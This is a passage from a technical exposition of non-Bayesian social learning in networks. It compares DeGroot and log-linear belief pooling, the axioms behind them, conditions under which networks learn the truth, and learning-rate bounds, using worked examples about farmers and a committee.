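The linear rules are harder to analyse because averaging is additive in probabilities while Bayes' rule is additive in log-odds, so no single scale makes both steps additive. In the recursion of Jadbabaie and colleagues, the matrix that multiplies the beliefs depends on those beliefs, because it contains the probability that each agent gave to its latest signal before seeing it.

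*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) shows that a broad class of smooth rules, including DeGroot's, can take a log-linear form if the weights may change with time. For example, the linear pool moves Clara to 0.646 before her second test, and the log-linear pool gives the same figure if her weights are 0.72 and 0.28 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. This lets us compare rules on one scale, but the DeGroot rule is still less simple than the log-linear one, because the weights in its log-linear form have to change whenever the beliefs do.

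The rules also differ in how they handle zero probabilities. Under the linear rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues, an agent who gives the true state probability zero comes to give it positive probability if a neighbour does. In a strongly connected network, one agent with a positive initial probability is enough for this belief to spread to everyone. Under the log-linear rule, one agent's zero spreads until everyone gives that state probability zero.

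### Four assumptions that imply the rule

In *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2017, published in *Econometrica* in 2018), Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie derive the log-linear rule from assumptions about how agents treat their neighbours' beliefs, rather than choosing it for convenience. They assume that agents apply Bayes' rule to their private signals, and that the social step, which turns the beliefs an agent has seen into an interim belief, is continuous. They then place four conditions on the social step.

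| Condition | Meaning | What an agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect recall | The agent uses only the current beliefs of itself and its neighbours | Use old reports too |
| Label neutrality | Renaming the states renames the result and changes nothing else | Lean towards one state whatever the neighbours believe |
| Monotonicity | If one neighbour's probability for a state rises and its other probabilities do not, the agent's probability for that state rises | Ignore a neighbour, or move away from it |
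| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Restricting attention to some of the states before or after pooling gives the same result | Average probabilities, as in the DeGroot rule |

If there are at least three states, these conditions imply that for every pair of states θ and φ

log-odds of θ against φ in the interim belief = sum over j of aᵢⱼ · (agent j's log-odds of θ against φ)

with every weight aᵢⱼ positive. The weights may differ between agents and change from period to period.

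Under imperfect recall, the proof needs to consider only the latest beliefs. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the earlier requirement that pooling beliefs and ruling out outcomes give the same result in either order. It implies that the log ratio of the agent's probabilities for two states depends only on the neighbours' log ratios for the same two states. By label neutrality, the same function g describes this dependence for every pair. When there are at least three states, g must satisfy the additive equation used to prove Dietrich's theorem on geometric rules, so g is a weighted sum. Monotonicity makes the weights positive.

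The additive equation already makes the weights the same for every pair of states, though Molavi and colleagues attribute this to label neutrality. Even if each pair had its own function, the functions would share one set of weights and could differ only by constants. Label neutrality removes those constants, which would act like a permanent extra opinion in favour of some states.

With two states, independence of irrelevant alternatives does not restrict the rule, because ruling out one state leaves only the other. The DeGroot rule therefore satisfies all four conditions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the log-linear rule for a yes-or-no question like the farmers', unless the agents use the same method for questions with more answers.

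With three states, the DeGroot rule fails the independence condition, because the result of linear pooling can depend on whether people rule out a state before or after pooling.

Molavi and colleagues show what the DeGroot rule requires instead. They replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with separability, under which an agent's interim probability for a state depends only on its neighbours' probabilities for that same state. By the reasoning behind McConway's theorem on marginalisation, the result, again for at least three states, is

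interim beliefᵢ(θ) = cᵢ + sum over j of aᵢⱼ · μⱼ(θ)

with positive weights and a constant cᵢ that is not negative. McConway's rules have no such constant, because the theorem also assumes unanimity.

Neither theorem requires the weights to sum to one. Suppose an agent's own probability and its only neighbour's are both 0.8. Under the log-linear rule, weights of ½ each keep the agent at 0.8, weights of 1 raise it to 0.94, and weights of ¼ lower it to 0.67. All three choices satisfy the four conditions, but only the first satisfies unanimity, which Molavi and colleagues assume separately when they study whether a network learns the truth. The linear rule restricts the weights more, because its probabilities must sum to one without rescaling. With K states, its weights must sum to 1 − K·cᵢ, so it can underweight neighbours' beliefs by mixing in a uniform distribution but cannot count their evidence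 more than once.

The theorems reduce the choice between the two rules to one between two kinds of independence. Separability is hard to defend as a principle of learning, since evidence that raises the probability of one state must lower that of others. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more plausible, but it is open to the same objection Yang raises to consistent updating, that the evidence may also show whom to trust.

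### How Bayesian agents combine beliefs

Molavi and colleagues defend their conditions partly by showing that, in some networks, fully Bayesian agents satisfy three of them and violate only imperfect recall. The result requires everyone to know the whole network and to know that everyone else is Bayesian. It also requires that if news can travel from j to i along two paths that share no one in between, i sees j's beliefs directly. This last requirement is met when everyone sees everyone, in a ring where each agent sees only the one before it, and in a hierarchy where people talk only to those directly above and below them.

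In such networks, a Bayesian agent's log-odds are also a weighted sum of its neighbours' log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of its own signal, but the sum includes every report its neighbours have ever made. The latest reports each have a weight of one, and older reports may have negative weights.

The farmers show why. If both were Bayesian, after the second season Clara would have odds of 3 × 3 × ½ = 4.5, from her two results and Dev's first. Dev would have odds of 3 × ½ × 2 = 3. Multiplying these at the start of the third season gives 13.5, which counts both first-season results twice. Dividing by the product of the first-season reports, 3 × ½ = 1.5, gives 9, the correct odds from all four tests. In log-odds, Clara adds the two latest reports and subtracts the two before them.

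The negative weight also makes sense because, for a given latest report from Dev, a more optimistic earlier one implies that what he has seen since was less favourable. If he had said 0.5 in the first season instead of 0.33, and still said 0.75 in the second, his second test would have had to be less favourable than it was.

In larger groups, the corrections become very large. If ten people all see one another, the formula gives the latest reports a weight of 1, those from the period before a weight of −9, and those from the period before that a weight of 81. No one would do this by instinct, but each person could get the same result by remembering only their own pooled log-odds from the previous period and subtracting nine times that number from the sum of the latest reports. In a small, fully connected group, imperfect recall is thus a stronger assumption about people's limitations than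 the length of the Bayesian formula suggests.

This shortcut is not available in other networks. Suppose four people, North, East, South and West, stand at the corners of a square, and each sees only the two people at adjacent corners. South's first signal reaches North through both East and West. In the third period, North can work out the sum of East's second log-likelihood ratio and South's first, and the sum of West's second and South's first. North needs the sum of all three ratios, which these two sums do not determine. North's best guess depends on what signals each person tends to receive, so Bayesian learning need not be log-linear.

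Normal distributions are an exception. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018) prove in *Supplement to “A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning”* that if everyone starts with a flat prior about an unknown number and receives normal signals, then on any network, Bayesian log-odds are a weighted sum of past reports. The weights depend on how precise each person's signals are, which everyone would have to know.

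The comparison with Bayesian agents supports the log-linear form better than it supports weights that sum to one. A Bayesian who forgets the old reports still gives each of the latest ones a weight of one, which produces the multiplicative pool. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin reach the same rule by assuming that people treat their sources as independent. Another argument is needed to explain why an agent would give its neighbours a total weight of one.

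### Learning without recall

Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2015) offer such an argument in *Learning without Recall*. After every agent has received one signal, an agent who knows its neighbours' priors can update correctly. It divides each neighbour's belief by that neighbour's prior to recover the likelihood of the neighbour's signal, then multiplies these likelihoods into its own belief. The agent repeats this calculation in every later period because it cannot remember how its neighbours reached their beliefs, so it treats each belief as the product of some prior and the likelihood of a single new signal.

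*Bayesian Learning without Recall* (2016), by the same authors, relates this to the psychological distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, habitual thinking. The agent reasons carefully once and then turns the result into a habit. The paper cites experiments in which simple rules described people's behaviour well.

What the habit amounts to depends on the prior that the agent imagines. Let γ be the log-odds of that prior, the same for everyone, and suppose the agent has d neighbours and does not use its own previous belief. Then

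new log-odds = signal + (sum of the neighbours' log-odds) − (d − 1)·γ

This is the earlier formula for experts with shared evidence, where γ represents what they had in common. If the agent always imagines a prior of even odds, γ is zero and each neighbour has a weight of one, as in the multiplicative pool. Rahimian and Jadbabaie propose that the agent instead use the geometric average of its neighbours' current beliefs as the prior. γ is then the mean of the neighbours' log-odds, and all but one of the d copies of this mean cancel, which leaves the equally weighted log-linear pool plus the signal.

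This argument shows that the weights sum to one only if an agent acts as if its neighbours' average belief consisted entirely of shared information. It explains less well why anyone would assume that, since Rahimian and Jadbabaie chose the prior by analogy with logarithmic opinion pools. Other priors produce other weights, including a rule in which the agent gives its own previous belief any chosen share.

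They also describe a simpler procedure that doesn't require the agent to imagine an average. In each period, the agent picks one neighbour at random, adopts that neighbour's belief as its prior and updates on its own signal. If it picks each neighbour with probability equal to the weight aᵢⱼ, its expected log-odds are the same as under the log-linear rule.

The log-linear form also requires agents to see each other's full beliefs. Rahimian and Jadbabaie find that when there are two states and agents see only which state their neighbours bet on, the same habit leads to weighted majority voting. If a neighbour's single signal would be right 75% of the time and the agent assumes even prior odds, the neighbour's bet on a state adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the agent's log-odds for that state, whether the neighbour is barely persuaded or nearly certain.

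### The update as a minimisation problem

Engineers have a different reason for the rule, which does not depend on how people think. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, begin with a known fact about Bayes' rule. After a signal s, the updated belief is the distribution π that minimises

KL(π‖μ) − sum over θ of π(θ) · ln ℓ(s given θ)

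where μ is the old belief and ℓ(s given θ) is the probability of the signal in state θ. The KL divergence penalises moving away from the old belief, and the other term rewards putting probability on states that explain the signal. An agent in a network has several beliefs to stay close to, so Nedić and colleagues replace the divergence with a weighted sum:

aᵢ₁·KL(π‖μ₁) + … + aᵢₙ·KL(π‖μₙ) − sum over θ of π(θ) · ln ℓᵢ(s given θ)

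The weighted sum equals the divergence from π to the log-linear pool plus a constant, by the identity from the section on scoring rules. The agent therefore solves the original problem with the pool in place of its old belief, so it pools the beliefs and then applies Bayes' rule.

Unlike the four conditions of Molavi and colleagues, this derivation fixes the total weight on beliefs. If the aᵢⱼ sum to some other number s*, the minimising distribution is proportional to

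[μ₁(θ)^aᵢ₁ · … · μₙ(θ)^aᵢₙ · ℓᵢ(s given θ)]^(1/s*)

so the exponents on the beliefs still sum to one. The signal then has a weight of 1/s*. With weights that sum to 2, a likelihood ratio of 4 counts as 2. The reason is that a belief on which all neighbours agree has no divergence from any of them, so only the signal can move the agent away from it. But the derivation cannot decide between the log-linear and DeGroot rules, because it takes the direction of the KL divergence as given, and the other direction leads to the linear pool.

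When none of their hypotheses is correct, the agents look for the one with the smallest total divergence, summed over all agents, from what they observe. In an example from Nedić and colleagues, two agents receive normal signals with variance 1 and true means of 1 and 2. Each of three hypotheses predicts a mean for each agent.

| Hypothesis | Predicted means | Agent 1's divergence | Agent 2's divergence | Total |
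|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Agent 1 alone cannot choose between the first two hypotheses, and agent 2 alone cannot choose between the last two. Together they can settle on hypothesis 2, although it is wrong about both means.

*Distributed Learning for Cooperative Inference* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2017) connects the update to stochastic mirror descent, an optimisation method that improves a solution using one random observation at each step. When the KL divergence measures distance and the step size is one, a single step is exactly Bayes' rule, and the network version of the step is the log-linear update. This extends the rule from finite lists of states to continuous quantities.

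When agents estimate an unknown proportion and start with beta distributions, they update by taking a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' parameters, then adding one to the first parameter after a success or to the second after a failure. In an example from the 2017 paper, four agents in a ring each watch a different process, with success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and look for the single rate that best fits all four, which is 0.5. Each gives its own belief a weight of 2/3 and each of its two neighbours 1/6. Suppose all start at (1, 1), and in the first period agents 1 and 2 see failures while agents 3 and 4 see successes. Agent 1 moves to (1, 2). In the second period, it pools this with agent 2's (1, 2) and agent 4's (2, 1) to get (1.17, 1.83), and a second failure brings it to (1.17, 2.83), with a mean of 0.29. Without pooling, it would have reached (1, 3), with a mean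 of 0.25.

The sum of each agent's parameters rises by one per period, whereas a statistician who saw all four of the group's observations would raise it by four. Since the weights sum to one, the agents average their evidence instead of adding it up, so each agent's belief ends up as spread out as that of someone who has seen a quarter of the group's data.

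## When a network learns the truth

Agents who average their evidence can still learn the truth, which means that their probability for the true state tends to one. Molavi and colleagues prove that under the log-linear rule every agent learns the truth, with probability one, if four conditions hold:

- The network is strongly connected.
- The signals are collectively informative, so for any two states, at least one agent receives signals that can tell them apart.
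- Every agent's weights sum to one.
- The weight that agents give their neighbours fades at a common rate slower than 1/t, where t is the number of periods, or does not fade at all.

Fixed weights meet the last condition automatically, and their exact values don't matter. No agent needs to know the shape of the network or be able to identify the state alone. The same conditions are enough when agents pool by the DeGroot rule and then apply Bayes' rule to their signals.

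### Why no signal keeps an outsized share

The proof uses an average that pooling leaves unchanged. Give each agent j an influence weight vⱼ, with the influence weights summing to one and

vⱼ = v₁·a₁ⱼ + … + vₙ·aₙⱼ

An agent has a large influence weight if influential agents give its beliefs large weights. In the earlier example, Clara gives her own belief a weight of 0.75 and Dev gives hers 0.5. Her influence weight is 2/3 and his is 1/3, since 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3.

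Pooling does not change the average of the agents' log-odds under these influence weights, so only new signals can change it. The farmers' first tests add 0.501 to this average and their second tests add 0.963, for a total of about 1.46. Their log-odds after two seasons, 1.749 and 0.896, have the same weighted average.

If the seed is better, Clara's tests add an average of 0.549 to her log-odds each season, and Dev's add 0.231 to his. Each figure is the KL divergence between the agent's signal probabilities under the true state and under the false one. A KL divergence is never negative, and at least one agent's is positive when the signals are collectively informative. By the law of large numbers, the weighted average therefore grows in proportion to time.

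The last step is to show that no agent falls too far behind the average. Repeated pooling pulls the agents' log-odds together, so with fixed weights the gaps between them stay bounded. If attention to neighbours fades in proportion to some λ, the gaps can grow to roughly 1/λ. These gaps are still small compared with t as long as λ fades more slowly than 1/t, which explains the last condition.

Molavi and colleagues describe the result in terms of the weight on each piece of evidence. Each season's signals have a total weight of one in Clara's log-odds, so the total after 100 seasons is 100. The weight on her own first test settles at about 2/3, less than 1% of that total. Unlike a Bayesian who saw every test, Clara doesn't weight them all equally, but she still learns because no single test keeps a large share of the total.

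### When agents stop listening

Suppose a novice with no signals of their own listens to an expert whose log-odds for the truth rise by one each period. In period t, the novice gives the expert a weight of 1/(2t^α), so the novice's log-odds rise by this weight times the gap between the expert's log-odds and their own. While the novice is far behind, the gap is close to t and the increase is about t^(1−α)/2.

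If α is 1.5, the increases add up to about √t, so the novice learns, but much more slowly than the expert. If α is 3, they add up to a finite total and the novice's probability never passes 0.68. The novice keeps learning only if α is at most 2.

The limit on α is lower when information must pass through more people. If someone else listens to the novice in the same way, that person's log-odds rise by an amount proportional to t^(2−2α) in each period, and the total of these increases is finite if α is above 1.5. With α = 1.7, the novice would learn the truth but the novice's listener would not.

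Molavi and colleagues prove a general version. The diameter δ of a network is the largest number of steps that information needs to get from one agent to another. If attention fades like 1/t^α with α above 1 + 1/δ, then for some kinds of signals part of the network stays uncertain forever. Since δ can be arbitrarily large, no α above 1 guarantees learning in every network. They also show that when everyone sees everyone and α is between 1 and 2, uninformed agents learn as slowly as in the example, with log-odds growing like t^(2−α).

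### Weights that do not sum to one

Take a single agent whose signals have log-likelihood ratios of +1 or −1. A signal points to the truth with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. If the agent doubles its past log-odds in each period before adding the new signal, then after t periods its log-odds are

2ᵗ⁻¹·y(1) + 2ᵗ⁻²·y(2) + … + 2·y(t−1) + y(t)

The first signal counts for 2ᵗ⁻¹, and all later signals together count for at most 2ᵗ⁻¹ − 1, so they can never reverse the first. The agent becomes certain of whatever the first signal favoured, and is wrong about 27% of the time.

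If the agent halves its past log-odds instead, they stay between −2 and 2, so its probability never passes 0.88. Even after a long run of favourable signals, one unfavourable signal brings that probability back to about one half, because the log-odds become about 2/2 − 1 = 0.

| Factor on past log-odds | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Certainty, wrong about 27% of the time |
| 1.1 | Certainty, wrong about 1% of the time |
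| 1 | Certainty, always right |
| 0.9 | Lasting doubt, probability always below 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | Lasting doubt, probability always below 0.88 |

Molavi and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in networks, for log-linear and many other rules. If every agent's weights sum to the same number above one, there is a positive chance that all agents become certain of a false state. If the sum is below one, nobody ever becomes certain. One bad signal may not mislead everyone in a network, but a run of them can if it lasts long enough to reach every agent. After that, the agents' shared error grows faster than new signals can correct it.

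The theorem is about the limit, where any departure from one prevents the network from learning the truth. In practice, the size of the departure matters a great deal. An agent with a factor of 0.9 is usually around 99% sure of the truth, which is enough for most decisions.

### Counting every neighbour in full

Levy and Razin (2018), in *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, study the multiplicative pool as a rule for repeated conversations. The pool gives every neighbour a weight of one. It is correct for one round of independent sources but not for repeated rounds.

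Suppose the farmers stop testing after the first season, when Clara's odds that the seed is better are 3 and Dev's are ½. One conversation under this rule gives them both odds of 1.5, a probability of 0.60, which is correct. If they talk again, each multiplies 1.5 by 1.5, and their probability rises to 0.69. Two more conversations raise it to 0.84 and then 0.96, although nobody has run another test. Each farmer's weights sum to two, so every conversation after the first doubles their log-odds.

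Repetition can also change which answer a group reaches. Suppose Clara talks to both Dev and a third farmer, Eve, who do not talk to each other. Clara's test is unfavourable, while Dev's and Eve's, which are each right two thirds of the time, are favourable. The correct odds that the seed is better are ⅓ × 2 × 2 = 4/3, a probability of 0.57. Clara reaches this value after one conversation, but her probability then falls to 0.37, 0.32 and 0.11. All three eventually become certain that the seed is worse.

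This happens because Clara's result reaches people by more routes than the others' results do. After many rounds, it counts about 1.41 times as much as Dev's or Eve's, enough to outweigh both. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) shows more generally that when signals arrive only at the start and agents treat their neighbours' beliefs as independent, beliefs concentrate near the states that best explain the signals, with central agents' signals counting for more. Levy and Razin show that a consensus can shift over time and that beliefs can polarise.

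Li and Tan (2020) use the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to illustrate the danger. A mother who hears the claim from her neighbours may pass it on, and it may then come back to her as stronger opinions against the vaccine. In their model, agents apply Bayes' rule as if their neighbours were the whole society.

Even fully rational people cannot always avoid counting evidence more than once. In *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2026), people with normally distributed signals act one after another, and their actions reveal their beliefs. Suppose the second and third people see only the first person's action, and the fourth sees only the second's and third's. The fourth person's best response is to give each of those two people's beliefs a weight of 2/3, which counts the first person's signal 4/3 times and the second and third people's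 signals 2/3 times each.

If k neighbours have all seen the same hidden person, the best weight on each is 2/(k + 1), and their combined actions are as informative as 4k/(k + 1) independent signals. A hundred such neighbours hold 101 signals in total, but observing their actions gives the equivalent of fewer than four. The weights on them sum to less than two, compared with 100 under Levy and Razin's rule. For Facebook friendship networks at American universities, Dasaratha and He calculate that even rational agents would lose between 25% and 74% of the available signals.

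### How far a rule can depart from the log-linear one

Molavi and colleagues also consider a wider class of rules, in which

interim beliefᵢ(θ) ∝ ψ(μ₁(θ), …, μₙ(θ))

and ψ is a smooth function that increases with each neighbour's probability. The log-linear rule takes ψ to be a weighted product, and the DeGroot rule takes it to be a weighted sum. Both belong to the family of power means:

ψ(x₁, …, xₙ) = (a₁·x₁^ξ + … + aₙ·xₙ^ξ)^(1/ξ)

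Setting ξ = 1 gives the DeGroot rule, letting ξ tend to zero gives the log-linear rule, and ξ = −1 gives a rule based on harmonic means.

Logarithmic curvature measures how far a rule is from the log-linear one. Let eⱼ be neighbour j's influence, meaning the percentage by which ψ rises when xⱼ rises by 1%. The logarithmic curvature between neighbours j and k is

κ = −(rate at which eⱼ changes as ln xₖ rises) / (eⱼ · eₖ)

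The curvature is zero under the log-linear rule, where influence never changes, and equals ξ everywhere for a power mean. An agent's probability for a state leans towards the neighbours most confident in that state if the curvature is positive, and towards those who doubt it most if the curvature is negative. For equally weighted reports of 0.5 and 0.001, the harmonic rule gives 0.003, the log-linear rule 0.031 and the DeGroot rule 0.25.

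Molavi and colleagues prove that, with fixed weights that sum to one, every agent learns the truth when the curvature stays between −1 and 1. Below −1, all agents may become certain of a false state for some networks and signals. Above 1, in some cases they almost never learn the truth.

The farmers can show why. Suppose that the seed is better, that Dev runs no tests, and that each farmer gives equal weight to both beliefs. They then always share the same interim belief. If they are almost certain that the seed is worse, a test by Clara with log-likelihood ratio y changes their log-odds by

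(1/ξ) · ln(½·e^(ξy) + ½)

If they are almost certain it is better, the change is −(1/ξ) · ln(½·e^(−ξy) + ½). The table gives the average change when Clara's test is right 75% of the time. A positive number means a move towards the truth.

| Rule | Almost certain of the false answer | Almost certain of the true answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −3 | −0.056 | +0.605 | May settle on either answer |
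| Harmonic, ξ = −1 | +0.131 | +0.418 | Learns |
| Log-linear, ξ = 0 | +0.275 | +0.275 | Learns |
| DeGroot, ξ = 1 | +0.418 | +0.131 | Learns |
| ξ = 3 | +0.605 | −0.056 | Never settles |

With ξ = −3, when farmers are almost certain of the false answer, an unfavourable test lowers their log-odds by 0.88, while a favourable one raises them by only 0.22. Favourable tests are three times as common, but the log-odds still fall on average.

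The limit of one arises because the likelihood ratio of the false answer to the true one averages one. Let R be the probability of Clara's result if the seed is worse, divided by its probability if the seed is better. When the seed is better, R averages 0.75 × ⅓ + 0.25 × 3 = 1. Under the harmonic rule, the average change near the false answer is minus the average of ln(½·R + ½). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, which here is ln 1 = 0, so the average change cannot be negative. When ξ = −3, the formula contains R³ instead of R, and the argument fails because R³ averages 6.8.

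Learning can also succeed when ξ is outside the interval from −1 to 1. With ξ = −2, the average change near the false answer is still positive, at +0.019. But it falls to −0.043 if both farmers give Clara's belief a weight of only a quarter. Inside the interval, learning does not depend on details such as these weights.

### Mixed and changing rules

These results assume that each agent keeps the same rule. In October 2026, Oukaci and colleagues extended the results to networks in which agents use different rules and change them over time. The network must stay strongly connected, and attention to neighbours must fade more slowly than 1/t. In every period, each agent's rule must have a curvature between −1 and 1 and return the shared belief when everyone agrees. Under these conditions, every agent learns the truth with probability one.

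The theorem allows an engineer to follow the most doubtful colleagues while a manager averages probabilities, and both can later switch to other rules. The changes must be fixed in advance, so the theorem does not cover an agent who changes rules in response to what it hears. Each agent's neighbours must also stay the same, though the weights on them can vary. The proof assumes that the agents' signals are independent of one another, although Oukaci and colleagues use this assumption only once and think it is unnecessary.

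They also argue that the 2018 proof for the DeGroot rule contains a mistake. That proof takes an agent's belief in the truth out of a conditional expectation because the belief has a positive lower bound, but the bound is not a constant, since it depends on the signals that arrive. The objection looks correct. The new proof keeps the belief inside the expectation, and its theorem includes the DeGroot rule as a special case.

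#### An exact log-linear form

In the log-linear form that Oukaci and colleagues give to every rule that meets their conditions, the agents' log-odds in favour of the truth, against any one false state, follow exactly

x(t+1) = E(t)·x(t) + y(t+1)

where the entries of E(t) are not negative and each row sums to one. The weight on a neighbour is that neighbour's influence, averaged along a path from the beliefs about the false state to the beliefs about the true one.

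For reports of 0.5 and 0.001, the DeGroot rule is equivalent to a log-linear pool that gives the extreme report a weight of 0.16. The weight is 0.50 under the log-linear rule and 0.84 under the harmonic rule. One theory can cover all three because each rule averages log-odds, and they differ only in the weights they give people at a given moment. These weights usually vary with the pair of states as well as the period, so the representation is more useful for proofs than for calculation.

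#### Bounds on the speed of learning

An agent's learning rate is how much the log of its probability for a false state falls per period in the long run. Under a fixed log-linear rule, this rate is an average of the agents' informativeness, measured by KL divergence (0.549 for Clara and 0.231 for Dev). Oukaci and colleagues show that the rate can move towards the informativeness of the best or the worst informed agent, depending on the sign of the curvature.

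Under the harmonic rule, an agent's probability for a false state is roughly at most a neighbour's probability divided by the weight on that neighbour. If one agent has almost ruled the state out, everyone who listens to that agent must nearly rule it out too. Under the DeGroot rule, an agent's probability is at least a neighbour's probability times the weight on that neighbour, so one agent who continues to find the false state plausible prevents everyone from ruling it out.

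When all agents use power means and their attention to neighbours fades towards zero more slowly than 1/t, the bounds on learning speed depend on ξ. If ξ is between −1 and some fixed negative number, everyone learns at least as fast as the best-informed agent would alone. If ξ is between some fixed positive number and 1, nobody learns faster than the worst-informed agent would alone. Both farmers therefore learn at a rate of at least 0.549 under the harmonic rule and at most 0.231 under the DeGroot rule. If one agent's signals cannot rule out a false state, the DeGroot bound is zero, and everyone's doubt shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

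When agents use different rules, an agent learns at least as fast as the best-informed agent it can reach through a chain in which everyone, including the agent reached, uses a rule with sufficiently negative curvature. Chains with positive curvature give a matching upper limit, set by the worst-informed agent reached. If both limits apply to the same agent, both chains lead to one person, whose informativeness determines that agent's learning rate.

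If attention does not fade, the bounds include a penalty that can make them useless. When agents give their neighbours a total weight of up to one half, the penalty for the harmonic rule is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is more than Clara's informativeness and makes the lower bound negative. With a total weight of at most 0.1, the penalty is 0.105 and the lower bound is 0.44.

A separate upper bound, which applies to every rule, is the learning rate of an imaginary agent who in each period receives whichever signal in the network most favours the truth. Oukaci and colleagues interpret this as the best that communication could achieve, but choosing that signal requires already knowing the truth. They could not show that the bound is tight, and it is loose in their own example below.

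#### A committee that changes its rule

In the example, a simulated committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers assesses a project. The project is viable, but it could instead have had a technical problem or a cost problem. Engineers get a favourable signal 70% of the time if the project is viable and 30% if it has a technical problem, but they cannot detect a cost problem. Economists can detect only cost problems, with the same accuracy. Managers can detect either problem, but less accurately, with favourable signals 55% of the time for a viable project and 45% otherwise.

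Every member sees all the others, and attention to others declines as 1/t^0.3. In one version, all members use the log-linear rule. In the other, engineers use the harmonic rule, economists the log-linear rule and managers the DeGroot rule. Oukaci and colleagues ran both versions 300 times without a meeting and 300 times with a meeting in period 10, after which everyone used the harmonic rule.

Beliefs in the true state approached one in all four cases, as the theorem requires. The meeting made doubt shrink faster, although it added no evidence, and the advantage grew with time. After a meeting, the rules members had used before made almost no difference. Without a meeting, the mixed committee did better than the committee that used only the log-linear rule.

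The difference in learning rates explains the gain. For ruling out a technical problem, each engineer's informativeness is 0.339, each manager's is 0.020 and each economist's is zero. The network learns at the average, 0.12, under the log-linear rule and at 0.339 or more under the harmonic rule. A Bayesian who saw all six members' signals would learn at 0.72, more than twice the harmonic rule's guaranteed rate. The general upper bound is 0.79, higher than the Bayesian's rate.

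Oukaci and colleagues conjecture that networks should use the harmonic rule with fading attention. Their evidence is that it has the best guaranteed rate among power means when all agents use the same kind of rule, but this doesn't show that it is the fastest. The recommendation also assumes that the agents understand their signals correctly, and the paper leaves open what happens when the agents don't. Under the harmonic rule, if one member wrongly becomes almost certain that the true state is false, everyone who listens to that member will nearly rule it out too.

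## How fast beliefs and decisions improve

Networks that all learn the truth can differ greatly in how long they take. Researchers measure speed by how quickly agents reduce either their belief in a false state or their risk of choosing the wrong state. Which rule is better sometimes depends on the measure.

### The learning rate of the log-linear rule

Under the log-linear rule with fixed weights, the powers of the trust matrix A determine how much each past signal counts. If the network is strongly connected and at least one agent gives its own belief some weight, every row of these powers approaches the influence weights v₁, …, vₙ. A signal from agent j that is more than a few periods old therefore has a weight of about vⱼ in everyone's log-odds.

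Let Dⱼ be agent j's informativeness, the KL divergence by which its signals favour the truth in an average period. Every agent's log-odds divided by the number of periods then tend to

rate = v₁·D₁ + … + vₙ·Dₙ

and belief in the false state shrinks roughly like e^(−rate·t).

Suppose agent 1 gives its own belief a weight of 0.8 and agent 2's a weight of 0.2, while agent 2 gives its own belief 0.6 and agent 1's 0.4. The influence weights sum to 1 and satisfy v₁ = 0.8·v₁ + 0.4·v₂, so v₁ is 2/3 and v₂ is 1/3. If only one agent has informative signals, and they provide 0.3 nats of information a period, the rate is 0.2 when that agent is agent 1 and 0.1 when it is agent 2. Starting from even odds, the typical odds on the false state after 50 periods are about 1 in 22,000 if agent 1 has the signals and 1 in 150 if agent 2 does.

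Both agents learn at the same rate, but if agent 1 is the informed one, agent 2's log-odds trail agent 1's by 0.5 on average, however long the process continues.

Agents in two networks with the same influence weights learn at the same rate, even if one network has many more links. Correlation between the agents' signals doesn't affect the rate either, because the formula uses each agent's divergence separately. Ten agents who all read one thermometer learn at the same rate as ten who each read their own, although the second group has far more evidence.

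### Why linear pooling is never faster

Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, compare the log-linear rule with a linear one, in which agents update on their signals and then take a weighted arithmetic mean of their neighbours' updated beliefs. They prove that under the linear rule, too, all agents' beliefs in a false state shrink at the same exponential rate, and that this rate is never higher than the rate under the log-linear rule.

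The reason is easiest to see when everyone hears everyone and uses the same weights. Let rⱼ be the probability of agent j's latest signal under the false state divided by its probability under the true state. Once beliefs are close to the truth, the signal multiplies agent j's probability for the false state by about rⱼ. Linear pooling averages these multipliers, while log-linear pooling averages their logarithms:

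linear rate = −average of ln(v₁·r₁ + … + vₙ·rₙ)

log-linear rate = −average of (v₁·ln r₁ + … + vₙ·ln rₙ)

The logarithm of a mean is never lower than the mean of the logarithms, so the linear rate is never higher than the log-linear rate. For the farmers Clara and Dev, whose signals provide 0.549 and 0.231 nats of information a season, equal weights give a log-linear rate of 0.390 and a linear rate of 0.230. The linear rate is slightly lower than the rate Dev, the less informed farmer, would achieve alone.

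In other networks, the linear rate has no simple formula, but Kayaalp and colleagues write the gap as a difference between two KL divergences. Take one agent's remaining doubt about the truth and trace it back through the network, and let uⱼ be the share that leads back to agent j. Going one step further back passes each agent's share on to the agents it listens to, which gives new shares u′ⱼ = u₁·a₁ⱼ + … + uₙ·aₙⱼ. Then

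log-linear rate − linear rate = long-run average of [KL(v‖u) − KL(v‖u′)]

Passing shares on in this way leaves the influence weights v unchanged and never moves another distribution further from v in KL divergence, so the gap cannot be negative.

Suppose every two agents listen to at least one agent in common, where each agent counts as listening to itself. Kayaalp and colleagues show that linear and log-linear pooling then have equal rates only when all agents' likelihood ratios always coincide, as if everyone saw the same signal. In sparser networks, the theorem guarantees only that linear pooling is no faster than log-linear pooling.

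#### The self-confident agent

A poorly informed agent who gives its own belief a high weight can slow learning across a whole linear network. Suppose agent 1 has no informative signals and gives its own belief a weight of 0.95. Linear pooling can then lower its probability for the false state by at most 5% a period, a rate of 0.051. All agents in a linear network share one rate, so none can learn faster than this, however informative the others' signals are.

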